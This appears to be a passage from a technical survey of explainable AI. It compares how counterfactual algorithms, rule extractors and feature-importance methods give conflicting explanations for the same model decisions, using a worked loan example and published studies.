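| Distance to a real approved applicant | €40,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | 2 | €0 |

The lender would approve all four. Income counts double in the score, so raising it alone gives the smallest total change. Straight-line distance squares each change, so two small changes give a shorter distance than one large one. If an extra euro of income takes three times as much effort as an extra euro of savings, the income route takes as much effort as saving 30,000 extra euros, while the savings route requires 20,000.

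The last three columns correspond to three common aims for counterfactuals: proximity (a small total change), sparsity (few changed features) and plausibility (resemblance to real data). No row is best on all three. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) describes a similar conflict. The nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, while a counterfactual surrounded by cases of the desired class usually lies well beyond it.

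Two reasonable measures can also rank the same candidates differently. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job who is refused a loan. Of five valid counterfactuals, the one with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The nearest by scaled straight-line distance raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and changes her age to 31. Its distance is 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the first, so a small difference in scaling determines whether the explanation mentions gender. A lender might prefer the explanation that leaves gender out.

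Even algorithms with the same aims can disagree, because they can combine those aims differently. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) took one input from each of two datasets and compared three ways of finding a counterfactual both close to the input and typical of the target class: using a weighted sum of the two aims, choosing the closest counterfactual among those typical enough, and choosing the most typical among those close enough. The resulting counterfactuals were in quite different parts of the data.

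### The ten algorithms

Brughmans and colleagues chose algorithms that treat the model as a black box and have public code. The algorithms fall into four families, although some implementations mix them.

Wachter and colleagues search for counterfactuals by gradient descent, which changes the input a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. CFproto also uses gradient descent, but adds a term to the loss that pulls the counterfactual towards a typical case of the target class.

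Other algorithms, namely WIT, NICE and CBR, start from a nearby real case. WIT and the plain version of NICE copy the nearest training case that received the other decision. Three other versions of NICE copy only some of that case's values, choosing them for proximity, sparsity or plausibility.

GeCo uses a genetic search, which randomly varies a pool of candidates and keeps the best ones in each round. SEDC uses a best-first search, which extends the most promising combination of feature changes until the model's decision changes.

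Brughmans and colleagues list DiCE under gradient descent, but the settings in their appendix show that they ran its random version. Hinns and colleagues describe this version as replacing one feature with a value from the training data, then two, and so on until the decision changes. The appendix also shows that they ran WIT on NICE's code with almost the same settings as plain NICE, so five of the ten algorithms are closely related.

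### Design and results

Brughmans and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and between 5 and 168 features. For each trained model, they explained 200 predictions with the ten counterfactual algorithms, SHAP and Anchors. Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule, chosen so that the model almost always makes the same prediction when the rule's conditions hold. The twelve methods make 192,000 explanations in total.

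For a counterfactual, the researchers counted a feature as part of the explanation if its value changed. They then calculated two figures for each case:

- Relative feature span is the share of all features that appear in at least one explanation.
- Relative feature exclusion is the share of all features that are absent from at least one explanation.

For the loan applicant, the income counterfactual and the savings counterfactual are enough to bring both figures to 100%, because each feature appears in only one of the two explanations.

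The table gives the averages over all datasets. Where two numbers appear, they are for the two kinds of model.

| Methods | Feature span | Feature exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Four algorithms that aim only at proximity or sparsity | 35.6–37.4% | 97.0–97.8% |
| Six algorithms that also aim at plausibility | 57.5–59.2% | 98.4–98.6% |
| All ten counterfactual algorithms | 62.1–63.3% | 99.6% |
| All ten, plus Anchors and SHAP | 72.8–73.9% | 99.8–99.9% |

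Anyone free to choose among the ten algorithms could therefore leave almost any feature out of an explanation, and could include nearly two thirds of them. The six plausibility algorithms produce most of this span, and the other four add less than five percentage points.

Results were nearly the same for random forests and neural networks. The average span differed by about one point, and the two sets of results had a correlation above 99%. This may be because many of the algorithms take their values from the same training cases whichever model they explain.

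### Nine answers for one woman in the census data

Brughmans and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a record from Adult, a US census dataset with 14 features. The record describes a 26-year-old widow who works 40 hours a week in local government. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year, and each algorithm looks for a change that would reverse the prediction.

| Algorithm | Features changed | What changes |
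|---|---|---|
| NICE for sparsity, NICE for proximity | 1 | Capital gain, from 0 to $8,614 |
| DiCE | 2 | Capital gain, to $28,533, and age, to 50 |
| GeCo | 5 | Marital status, race, age, sampling weight, native country |
| Plain NICE, NICE for plausibility | 6 | Race, age, sampling weight, capital gain, hours, native country |
| SEDC | 6 | Marital status, relationship, sex, age, education (recorded twice) |
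| WIT | 7 | Marital status, relationship, race, age, sampling weight, occupation, native country |
| CFproto | 10 | Employer, relationship, sex, age, sampling weight, education (recorded twice), occupation, hours, native country |
| CBR | – | Found no counterfactual |

Thirteen of the 14 features change in at least one row, so the span is 93%. No feature changes in every row, so the exclusion is 100%. With only the CFproto and WIT rows, the span would be 12 of 14 features, or 86%. Five features change in both rows, so the exclusion would be 9 of 14, or 64%, although the paper reports 57%.

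Someone who wanted to hide the role of sex and race could show the woman the DiCE explanation. Brughmans and colleagues also suggest NICE's plausibility version for this purpose, but in their own table that version changes her race.

Several of the counterfactuals are hard to take seriously. GeCo makes the woman 17 years old. SEDC turns her into a never-married man whose relationship to the household is "wife". GeCo also changes the sampling weight, which records how many people the census entry stands for, from 195,693 to 195,695, and this counts as much towards the span as a change of sex.

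Some of the changes are also unnecessary. Plain NICE raises capital gain to $8,614 and changes five other features, including race. The sparsity version shows that the same capital gain is enough on its own. A reader who saw race in the longer explanation might conclude that it affected the decision, but the example gives no evidence of that. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

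*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that, as with *Adult*, explanations from ten counterfactual algorithms vary widely for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

### How much of the span is disagreement

Part of the span reflects the length of the explanations. NICE's sparsity version changes about 14% to 16% of features on average, and GeCo changes about 74%. A long explanation raises the span even if it contains everything in the shorter ones. For example, plain NICE changes every feature that its sparsity version changes, but about half of the features plain NICE changes are missing from the sparsity version's explanations.

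Length also helps explain the gap between the plausibility and proximity groups, as Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge. The plausibility group has longer explanations, and six algorithms to the proximity group's four. The order reverses on another measure from the same paper, the share of one explanation's features that are missing from a second explanation. Averaged within each group, this share is about 39% for the plausibility algorithms and 46% to 50% for the proximity ones. Two lists of features must overlap if they are long enough, but can easily have nothing in common if they are short.

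An exclusion figure close to 100% was likely with ten algorithms, because a feature is excluded if any one of them leaves it unchanged. NICE's sparsity version alone leaves out about 85% of features.

The span varied from about 20% on two chess datasets to 100% on several others. The results suggest that this variation is related to the type of feature. Brughmans and colleagues concluded that it seems random, having found only weak correlations with the number of features and the model's accuracy. The span averages about 91% on the ten datasets with only numerical features, and 41% to 45% on the 14 with only categorical features, such as yes-or-no answers. Two real cases rarely have exactly the same value for a continuous measurement, so an algorithm that copies a real case changes nearly every measurement, if only slightly. The main exception among the numerical datasets is a collection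 of spam emails, with a span of 36% to 38%. Most of its features are word frequencies, which are zero in most emails.

GeCo changes 74% of the features on average, but the span of all ten algorithms averages 62% to 63%. The span includes every feature that GeCo changes, so it can't be smaller than GeCo's share in any one case. The two averages must therefore cover different cases, perhaps because GeCo found no counterfactual for some of them.

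Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactual algorithms may disagree more than importance methods do, but their comparison gives no evidence either way. They contrast their results with the 100% agreement that Krishna and colleagues reported for the top seven features on COMPAS. That dataset has only seven features, so any two methods would have agreed perfectly.

Random variation also accounts for some of the differences. Brughmans and colleagues generated one explanation per algorithm for each case, but DiCE and GeCo can return a different explanation on every run. Hinns and colleagues measured this by running DiCE's random version on 500 people from Adult. They changed the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, 50 times for the search and 50 times for training the random forest. The average number of changed features varied more with the search seed than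 with the training seed. Results differed more between versions of DiCE than between repeated runs of the random version.

They also repeated every run with the sensitive features locked. Locking features only removes options, so an exhaustive search could never find a counterfactual that changes fewer features than before. Yet in 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs changed fewer features on average. DiCE, for example, stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, which may be far from the best.

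### The case for several counterfactuals

A wide choice of counterfactuals can be an advantage. A refused applicant can't act on a counterfactual that requires being younger, but might be able to act on one that involves savings. Wachter and colleagues argued from the beginning that several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the closest one alone, because people differ in what they can change.

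Laugel and colleagues also argue that people learn complex ideas better from several explanations. In medical education research, students given a single analogy were at high risk of misunderstanding the concept. In another experiment, people given several explanations of a classifier understood it better and were more satisfied. Laugel and colleagues further argue that designers rarely know what a user needs, so it makes sense to let the user choose.

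An algorithm that returns several counterfactuals needs some way to keep them apart. One common method is to add a diversity term to the loss, which rewards distance between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals p and q, a simple version is

d(x, p) + d(x, q) − w × d(p, q)

Suppose d is the total change and the lender must approve both p and q. If w is below ⅓, the best pair for the loan applicant is the income counterfactual twice. If w is between ⅓ and 1, the best pair is the income and savings counterfactuals. Whether the applicant hears about savings therefore depends on the designer's choice of w.

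Laugel and colleagues note that many algorithms start to return redundant counterfactuals when asked for more. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a case is an outlier, avoids near-copies by dividing the input space into regions and accepting at most one counterfactual from each.

User studies support tailoring the options to the person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that people generally find counterfactuals more actionable than importance scores, but that one that doesn't suit the user's needs may be worse than these scores. People also prefer personalised plans to generic ones. They benefit more from ruling out or limiting certain changes than from ranking features by priority.

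### Features that affect each other

All four loan counterfactuals assume that the applicant can change one feature without affecting the other. Suppose that every extra €10,000 of income adds €5,000 to the applicant's savings. A rise of €8,000 in income then brings savings to €24,000 and the score to 10, so the applicant doesn't need the full €10,000 rise that the counterfactual recommends. But suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, and every extra €10,000 of income reduces savings by €5,000. An applicant who follows the same advice ends up at (4, 1.5), scores 9.5 and is refused again.

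Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that counterfactuals are useful without them, for instance in helping people check their data for errors. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, objected that changing a feature in the model may not correspond to any real-world action. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* describes a shift from seeking the nearest counterfactual to seeking the action that needs the least effort, after accounting for how it affects other features. Finding that action requires causal knowledge that a lender may not have.

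One way to allow for side effects is to look for a change that works whatever happens to the other features. In the loan model, an income of €50,000 is enough for approval even with no savings. Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing algorithms produce the same type, which only has to change the decision when everything else stays fixed. They also prove that for some inputs, no new values guarantee a different decision regardless of the other features, so no algorithm can always supply them.

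The model itself may change as well. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) describes an example with three equally accurate loan models that all refuse the same applicant. Asking for less than £10,000 would change the decision of only one model, while repaying over more than ten years would change all three. Both counterfactuals alter one yes-or-no feature, so they are equally close to the original application. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for counterfactuals like the second one. It approximates the set of nearly equally accurate models with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of model parameters, and returns changes that work for every model inside it.

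### Narrowing the choice

*Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) mentions adding a term to the loss to reduce a large set of counterfactuals to one. The designer still has to choose that term.

Stępka and colleagues instead collect counterfactuals from several algorithms and remove any that are invalid or require impossible changes. They then discard any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In their experiments, this step removed about 80% of the candidates on average. Finally, they select the remaining counterfactual closest to an ideal one with the best value on every criterion. They want a single answer because research on consumer choice suggests that people make worse choices when they have too many options.

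The four loan counterfactuals illustrate the procedure, with the last three columns of the earlier table as criteria. The savings counterfactual drops out first, because the income counterfactual has a smaller total change and equals it on the other two criteria. The ideal has a total change of €10,000, one changed feature and no distance to an approved applicant. With each criterion scaled from 0 to 1, the income counterfactual is 1.00 away from the ideal, the straight-line one 1.30 and the copied applicant 1.41. The procedure therefore selects the income counterfactual, which requires earning €10,000 more.

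The procedure discarded the savings counterfactual, which was the only one of the four useful to an applicant on a fixed salary. It can keep that counterfactual if someone marks income as unchangeable beforehand, but this requires knowing the applicant's situation. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still finds no single best algorithm, and notes that even very similar algorithms can produce counterfactuals that change different features.

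In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. They are mainly concerned with people who want to contest a decision, since a counterfactual chosen by an algorithm is an inefficient way to discover, say, an error in the lender's records. The applicant on a fixed salary could use the same access to enter savings of €40,000 and learn that the lender would approve the loan.

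## Different rule sets extracted from the same model

A counterfactual explains one decision, but an auditor checking a lender's whole policy needs something broader, such as a short list of rules that reproduces the model's decisions. For the six loan applicants, the income rule ("approve if income is at least €40,000") and the savings rule ("approve if savings are at least €30,000") reproduce the decisions equally well, and both correctly predict that the model refuses the applicant at (3, 2). But someone reading the income rule would attribute that refusal to income, while someone reading the savings rule would attribute it to savings.

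Standard software for building decision trees runs into the same tie. CART, a common algorithm, tries every possible split and scores it with the Gini index. If the model approves a share p of the cases in a group, the group's index is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². The index is 0 when the model makes the same decision for every case in the group and 0.5 when its decisions are evenly divided.

| Split | Applicants below it | Applicants at or above it | Weighted average |
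|---|---|---|---|
| Income of €40,000 | 3 refusals, 1 approval: 0.375 | 2 approvals: 0 | 0.25 |
| Savings of €30,000 | 2 refusals: 0 | 3 approvals, 1 refusal: 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Savings of €40,000 | 3 refusals, 1 approval: 0.375 | 2 approvals: 0 | 0.25 |

All the other splits score 0.4, which is worse. The program has to pick one of the three at random or by an arbitrary convention, such as the order of the columns.

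### Two routes to a rule set

Pedagogical methods run the model on many inputs and fit rules or a tree to its outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules from the model's internal structure. The more common terms are model-agnostic, for methods that work on any black box, and model-specific, for methods that need a particular type of model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses these terms for explanation methods in general.

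The second route is easiest for models made of decision trees, because each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is already a rule. But a random forest may contain thousands of paths. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta, 2024) describes two ways to reduce that number. RuleFit turns every path into a yes-or-no feature, adds the original features, and fits a linear model that gives most of them a weight of zero. RuleCOSI merges and prunes the paths until a short list remains. RuleFit therefore produces weighted rules that add up to a score, while RuleCOSI produces ordinary if-then rules from the same trees.

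An analyst who could see the loan formula, 2 × income + savings, could also write down exact rules. If all amounts are multiples of €10,000, six rules reproduce the model perfectly. Each rule sets a minimum income and minimum savings for approval: €50,000 with no savings, €40,000 with €20,000, €30,000 with €40,000, and so on down to no income with €100,000. An analyst who can only submit applications has to work out this pattern from the model's decisions.

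### TREPAN step by step

The tree-extraction method that Craven and Shavlik published in the 1990s is called TREPAN, and it takes the pedagogical route. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, describe how it works:

1. TREPAN replaces the true outcomes in the training data with the black box's own predictions.
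2. If too few cases reach a node of the tree, it invents more. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution, keeps only cases that satisfy the conditions leading to the node, and asks the black box to classify them.
3. It chooses the split with the best gain ratio, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the black box's answer, adjusted for the sizes of the resulting groups.
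4. It next expands the node n with the highest value of reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node. This is where the tree has the most errors left to fix.
5. It stops when the tree reaches a size set by the user, or when each node almost certainly contains only one class.

Suppose the queries cover all 25 combinations of income and savings from €10,000 to €50,000, in steps of €10,000. The loan model approves 11 of them. The best first split is at an income of €30,000. The model refuses all ten applicants below it, so TREPAN doesn't split that node again. The model approves 11 of the other 15, so if the tree labels them all "approve", the node's value is 15/25 × 4/15 = 0.16. TREPAN splits this node at savings of €40,000, and the model approves everyone with at least that much. Nine applicants remain, and their best split is at an income of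 €40,000.

The finished tree approves anyone with an income of at least €40,000, or of at least €30,000 if they also have savings of at least €40,000. It matches the model on 24 of the 25 applicants, all except (4, 1). CART, which scores splits with the Gini index, would instead have split first at €40,000 of income, so even the scoring formula can change the top of the tree.

### Choices that change the rules

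Guidotti and colleagues list several rule languages. In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the case, while in a decision set each rule applies independently of the others. An m-of-n rule applies when at least m of its n conditions hold. TREPAN can search for such rules, and one of them would replace the whole tree in the example: approve if at least two of "income of €30,000 or more", "income of €40,000 or more" and "savings of €40,000 or more" are true. This rule gives the same decisions as the tree, but its three conditions appear to count equally.

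The cases an extractor uses to query the model matter even more. The table shows the fidelity of five rules for the same loan model on three groups: the original six applicants, the 25 combinations, and the five of those combinations with an income of €30,000.

| Approve if | Six applicants | All 25 | Income of €30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income is at least €40,000 | 83% | 88% | 60% |
| Savings are at least €30,000 | 83% | 60% | 80% |
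| Savings are at least €40,000 | 83% | 64% | 100% |
| Income or savings are at least €40,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Income is at least €40,000, or income is at least €30,000 and savings at least €40,000 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Among the tied rules, the income rule matches the model best across all 25 combinations, while the savings rule matches it best for people who earn €30,000. The fourth rule matches the model on all six applicants but does worse across the 25 combinations than the income rule alone. Perfect fidelity on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a rule matches the model on other inputs.

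Rule extractors differ in the cases they use. Two of the methods that Vilone and Longo tested, REFNE and C4.5Rule-PANE, draw each feature's value at random from its whole range. Others add a little noise to real cases or use only real cases.

This choice matters most when features are correlated. If every applicant's savings equalled their income, "income of at least €40,000" and "savings of at least €40,000" would both have perfect fidelity on real applicants, and a tree would mention only one of them. Drawing the features separately would reveal that income counts double, but only by testing the model on applicants who do not exist. The dispute over interventional and conditional SHAP values is about the same problem.

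### Five extractors on fifteen neural networks

Vilone and Longo trained a neural network with two hidden layers on each of 15 public data sets, then applied the same five rule extractors to every network. Before training, they dropped one feature from each strongly correlated pair, which removed one possible source of disagreement. The table gives the results for Adult, the census data on income.

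| Extractor | Number of rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 1,152 | 16.5 | 98% |
| TREPAN | 9 | 4.6 | 90% |
| RxREN | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| REFNE | 822 | 2 | 48% |
| RxNCM | 2 | 1 | 30% |

These differences come from how the methods were designed. C4.5Rule-PANE had no limit on rule length. REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule, because its designers considered longer rules unintelligible, and it discards any rule that falls below a fidelity threshold. RxREN and RxNCM examine one feature at a time, so they miss any effect that depends on a combination of features. On two-class data, RxNCM's 30% is worse than random guessing.

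Short rule sets lose more fidelity on some datasets than on others. On a Portuguese bank's marketing records, TREPAN reached 97% fidelity with two rules, while C4.5Rule-PANE needed 1,079 to reach 98%. On images of the 26 capital letters, TREPAN produced four rules, too few to name every letter, and reached only 15%, compared with 80% for a set of 13,826 rules.

A rule set can also have high fidelity without explaining much about the network. On records of credit card clients in Taiwan, TREPAN, RxREN and RxNCM all had 92.5% fidelity. TREPAN used three rules with about 12 conditions each. RxREN and RxNCM each produced one rule with a single condition, so they predicted the same outcome for practically every client. A reader would learn almost nothing from those two rules about why the network expects some clients to default.

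Vilone and Longo ranked the extractors on eight measures, including fidelity, completeness and length, and tested whether any ranked consistently higher or lower than the rest. They found weak evidence of this on only one data set, where REFNE seemed worst, and concluded that no method is best. But the test gives brevity and fidelity equal weight, so a method that sacrifices one for the other tends to rank in the middle. C4.5Rule-PANE ranked first for fidelity on all 15 data sets. The study compares the extractors' scores rather than the features in their rules, so it doesn't show how often two extractors would give different reasons for the same decision.

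### Trees that change with the random sample

An extractor that invents its own cases can return a different tree each time it runs. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, asked how many invented cases it takes to get the same tree again. Suppose the best split and its closest rival differ by Δ in their Gini scores, and σ² is the variance of a single case's contribution to that difference. Their test then requires roughly

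n ≥ 2z²σ² / Δ²

cases, where z is 1.28 if the user accepts a 10% risk that a fresh sample would favour the rival. With σ = 0.5, a difference of 0.01 requires about 8,200 cases and a difference of 0.001 about 820,000. If the two splits are exactly tied, as on the six loan applicants, no number is enough. A change near the top of the tree also alters everything below it.

In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues built 100 surrogate trees for the same random forest, with a cap on the number of cases per split. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was a million. In a companion test, such trees agreed with their forests on about 95% of cases, and raising the cap made little difference. Checking only this agreement, or fidelity, would not have revealed that the trees were unstable.

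Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on the answers of 836 people to an 88-question survey for depression. With up to 500,000 invented cases per split, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It uses at most five questions per person and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. They add that random variation between runs matters if the tree is meant to explain the forest, but matters less if the tree replaces it, because the clinic then decides by the tree itself. They kept each forest fixed, so they did not measure how much a tree would change if the forest had been trained on different patients.

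Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, measured how stable rules are by the features in them. They drew ten random samples of the training data and extracted a small tree from each to explain the same kind of model. For every pair of trees, they calculated the overlap by dividing the number of features in both trees by the number in either. Across nine data sets of text and online behaviour, the average overlap ranged from 6% to 38%. For a model that predicts users' gender from the Facebook pages they like, the trees matched 75% of its predictions but had an average overlap of only 12%.

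These are difficult cases, with between 1,682 and 190,991 features, many of which carry similar information. Ramon and colleagues then grouped the original features into broader categories. On one set of film-viewing records, replacing 3,883 films with ten categories raised the overlap from 9% to 75% and fidelity from 76% to 79%. Some of the gain in overlap is automatic, because trees with up to 31 splits are almost certain to share features when only ten are available. Larger rule sets generally had higher fidelity and lower stability.

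### Whether the surrogate uses the model's features

A surrogate can copy a model's decisions while relying on different features. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, tested this on 30 data sets, with random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines as the black boxes. Their extractor produces one rule for each case. It starts with an empty rule, keeps adding whichever condition most improves the rule's precision, and then removes unnecessary conditions.

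They compared the features in each rule with the same number of the black box's most important features, using the same overlap measure as Ramon and colleagues. For example, a rule with two features, only one of which is among the black box's top two, scores 1/3.

| Black box | Ordinary rules | Rules guided by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.18 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.71 |
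| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.24 | 0.74–0.76 |

The ordinary rules reproduced the black boxes' decisions on the training data almost perfectly. Yet for random forests and support vector machines the median overlap was zero, so at least half of the rules contained none of the top features. To increase the overlap, the researchers let the extractor consider only the most important feature at first, then added the others in order of importance. This worked but lowered fidelity, slightly when each case had its own importance ranking and more clearly when all cases shared one.

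The low overlap for ordinary rules is partly to be expected, because each rule covers only part of the data, while the comparison used a ranking for the whole model. A feature can matter in one region without mattering much overall. The overlap for guided rules is high partly because the extractor receives the same ranking that is later used to score its rules.

One case study concerns a borrower whom gradient-boosted trees correctly classified as a bad risk. The guided rule requires a loan length of at least 44 months and a loan amount between 6,544 and 7,118. The ordinary rule combines the same loan length with a skilled job and an age of at least seven, a condition every borrower meets. Anchors, the local rule method, gives ten conditions, including sex, housing and the purpose of the loan. All three rules had perfect precision. For a second borrower, the guided rule used only the instalment,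 while the other two used age, purpose and loan amount but not the instalment.

When feature importance guides rule extraction, disagreements between importance methods also carry over to the rules. For the loan applicant at (3, 2), the baseline determines whether income or savings ranks first, so it would also determine which one a guided extractor put in its rule.

### Rules built from local explanations

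Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, examined this dependence directly. CFIRE is an algorithm that combines many local importance scores into global rules. For each class, it works as follows:

1. It runs a local method, such as LIME, on every case that the black box puts in the class, and keeps each feature with more than 1% of the total score.
2. It finds sets of features that are often important together.
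3. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the relevant cases, such as an income between €40,000 and €50,000 with savings between €30,000 and €40,000. If the box contains too many cases from other classes, a small decision tree divides it.
4. It selects boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most remaining cases.

CFIRE does this separately with KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and keeps the rule set that best matches the black box. Müller and colleagues tested it on 14 data sets, with 50 equally accurate neural networks for each. It produced better-than-chance rules for every class in all but 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors, when limited to the same number of rules, failed to do so for 564. Without the limit, Anchors failed for only 65 but needed 2.2 times as many rules on average. On a set of home-loan applications, CFIRE's 14 rules had an F1 score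 of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for 68 rules from Anchors. (The F1 score falls when rules are wrong and when they leave cases uncovered.)

The choice of local method could change the rules completely. One network predicted whether past blood donors would give again. The table shows the rules that CFIRE extracted from it with two local methods.

| Local method | Rule for "will not donate" | Rule for "will donate" | F1 score |
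|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Total given so far is 250–4,250 | Total is 1,250–8,500 and last donation was 1–4 months ago | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | Last donation was up to 23 months ago and first was 2–98 months ago | Total is 4,625–8,500 | 0.90 |

A reader of the first pair would conclude that a recent donation makes another one more likely. In the second pair, the date of the last donation appears only in the rule that predicts someone will not donate. The scores give no reason to prefer either account.

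On other data, the local method also affected the quality of the rules. For a set of wine measurements, the rules had an average precision of 0.86 with KernelSHAP, 0.85 with LIME and 0.53 with Integrated Gradients. One local method was best on all four measures (F1, precision, coverage and length) for only 120 of 696 networks. Among those 120, the best method was KernelSHAP in 52% of cases, Integrated Gradients in 27% and LIME in 21%.

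CFIRE therefore handles disagreement between importance methods by choosing the one whose rules best match the black box's decisions. This criterion is fidelity, which the blood donation example shows may be a poor guide to the features. The rules can also differ from the importance scores they came from. On a set of breast cancer records, Integrated Gradients had marked 98% of the features in the applicable rules as important for the case, but with LIME the figure was only 31%.

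Researchers have measured disagreement between rule extractors far less than disagreement between importance methods. No study of rules seems to match the feature-by-feature comparisons that Krishna and colleagues made for importance methods and Brughmans and colleagues made for counterfactuals. Vilone and Longo compared several extractors but not the features in their rules. Ramon and colleagues compared features but used only one extractor, Kozielski and colleagues compared rules mainly with importance rankings, and Müller and colleagues showed conflicting rule sets for only two networks. Extractors with the same fidelity can produce rules that use different features, but it is unclear how often this happens.

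### Training a readable model instead

A lender could avoid the problem by using a small set of rules to make its decisions. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a paper about communicating the risks of radiotherapy, describes this as an influential position for high-stakes fields such as healthcare. People can inspect and verify the actual decision process instead of relying on an approximation. If the lender approved everyone with an income of at least €40,000 and nobody else, income would be the only correct explanation for why it refused the applicant at (3, 2).

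The results of Kozielski and colleagues give this position some indirect support. They also trained rules on the original outcomes instead of the black box's predictions. For random forests and gradient-boosted trees, these rules agreed with the black box on new cases about as well as rules trained to imitate it. Average agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. Imitation helped noticeably only for support vector machines, where it raised agreement from 0.72–0.77 to 0.83–0.84.

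The main drawback is lost accuracy, and the loss varies with the data. On the Facebook likes, the full model predicted gender correctly for 85% of users, and a small tree extracted from it did so for 75%. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier research showing that behavioural data often contain thousands of weakly informative features, which a short rule set has to leave out. On data from a Czech dating site, they report that a small tree was more accurate than the full model (94% against 83%), and they advise checking for such cases before explaining a black box. The figures for that site should be treated with caution, however, because another surrogate in the same comparison is reported to have 99.6% accuracy and to agree with the full model on 93.1% of cases. Two models that agree that often cannot differ in accuracy by 17 percentage points.

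With a readable model, the choice between rules also comes earlier, when the model is trained. Zhou and colleagues point out that greedy tree-building is unstable on ordinary training data too. A slightly different set of past borrowers could therefore have produced a policy based on savings. Choosing between the rules would then affect whom the lender approves as well as how it explains its decisions. For example, the income rule would refuse the applicant at (3, 5), whom the original formula approves.

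Rules can also be hard to read. According to *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, clinicians and patients can struggle when several rules contribute to one prediction, or when the same clinical measurement appears in many different rule conditions.

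## Credit and hospital models explained by importance scores, counterfactuals and rules

Explanations of different kinds are harder to compare than two rankings or two rule sets, because one may be a list of scores, another a changed input and another a set of conditions. Mothilal and colleagues compared importance scores with counterfactuals by asking whether each feature's value was necessary for the model's output and whether it was sufficient.

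### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature's value is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it preserves the output whatever else changes. Few features in a real model pass either test every time, so Mothilal and colleagues measure how often they pass. Suppose an input has the value a for one feature and the values b for the rest, and the model f gives the output y. In simplified notation, the measures are

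Necessity: α = Pr(f(a′, b) ≠ y), where a′ is a random other value of the feature

Sufficiency: β = Pr(f(a, b′) = y), where b′ is a random set of values for the other features

The loan model approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least €100,000. The refused applicant has an income of €30,000 and savings of €20,000. In this example, each feature can take five values, from €10,000 to €50,000 in steps of €10,000. Two of the four other incomes would bring approval, so the necessity of income for the refusal is 2/4. With income fixed at €30,000, the model refuses the applicant at three of the five levels of savings, so the sufficiency of income is 3/5. Savings have the same necessity and sufficiency, although income's importance score was twice as large.

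Trying every combination is impractical for a model with many features, so Mothilal and colleagues estimate both measures with a counterfactual algorithm. For necessity, they let the algorithm change only the feature in question, and divide the number of different valid counterfactuals it finds by the number they asked for. For sufficiency, they hold that feature fixed, let the algorithm change all the others, and measure how far its success rate falls from when it could change every feature. If the success rate is 100% when every feature can change and 90% when income is fixed, the sufficiency of income is 10%.

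The estimates can be far from the probabilities. For the loan applicant, a search that changes only income reverses the decision, so the estimated necessity is 100% instead of 50%. A search that keeps income fixed also reverses the decision, by raising savings, so the estimated sufficiency is 0% instead of 60%. A feature gets a high sufficiency estimate only if the algorithm can rarely reverse the decision without changing that feature.

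### A model with two features

Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the difference between feature importance and counterfactual explanations with a model that outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Both features range from 0 to 1. At the input (1, 1), the sum is 0.55, so the output is 1. Lowering x₁ to 0.88 reduces the sum to 0.496, and lowering x₂ to 0.49 reduces it to 0.499, so either change alone switches the output to 0.

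The table shows the scores they report, followed by the exact necessity and sufficiency. A feature's counterfactual score is the share of counterfactuals in which that feature changed.

| Method or measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median as baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Counterfactuals from the algorithm of Wachter and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.975 |
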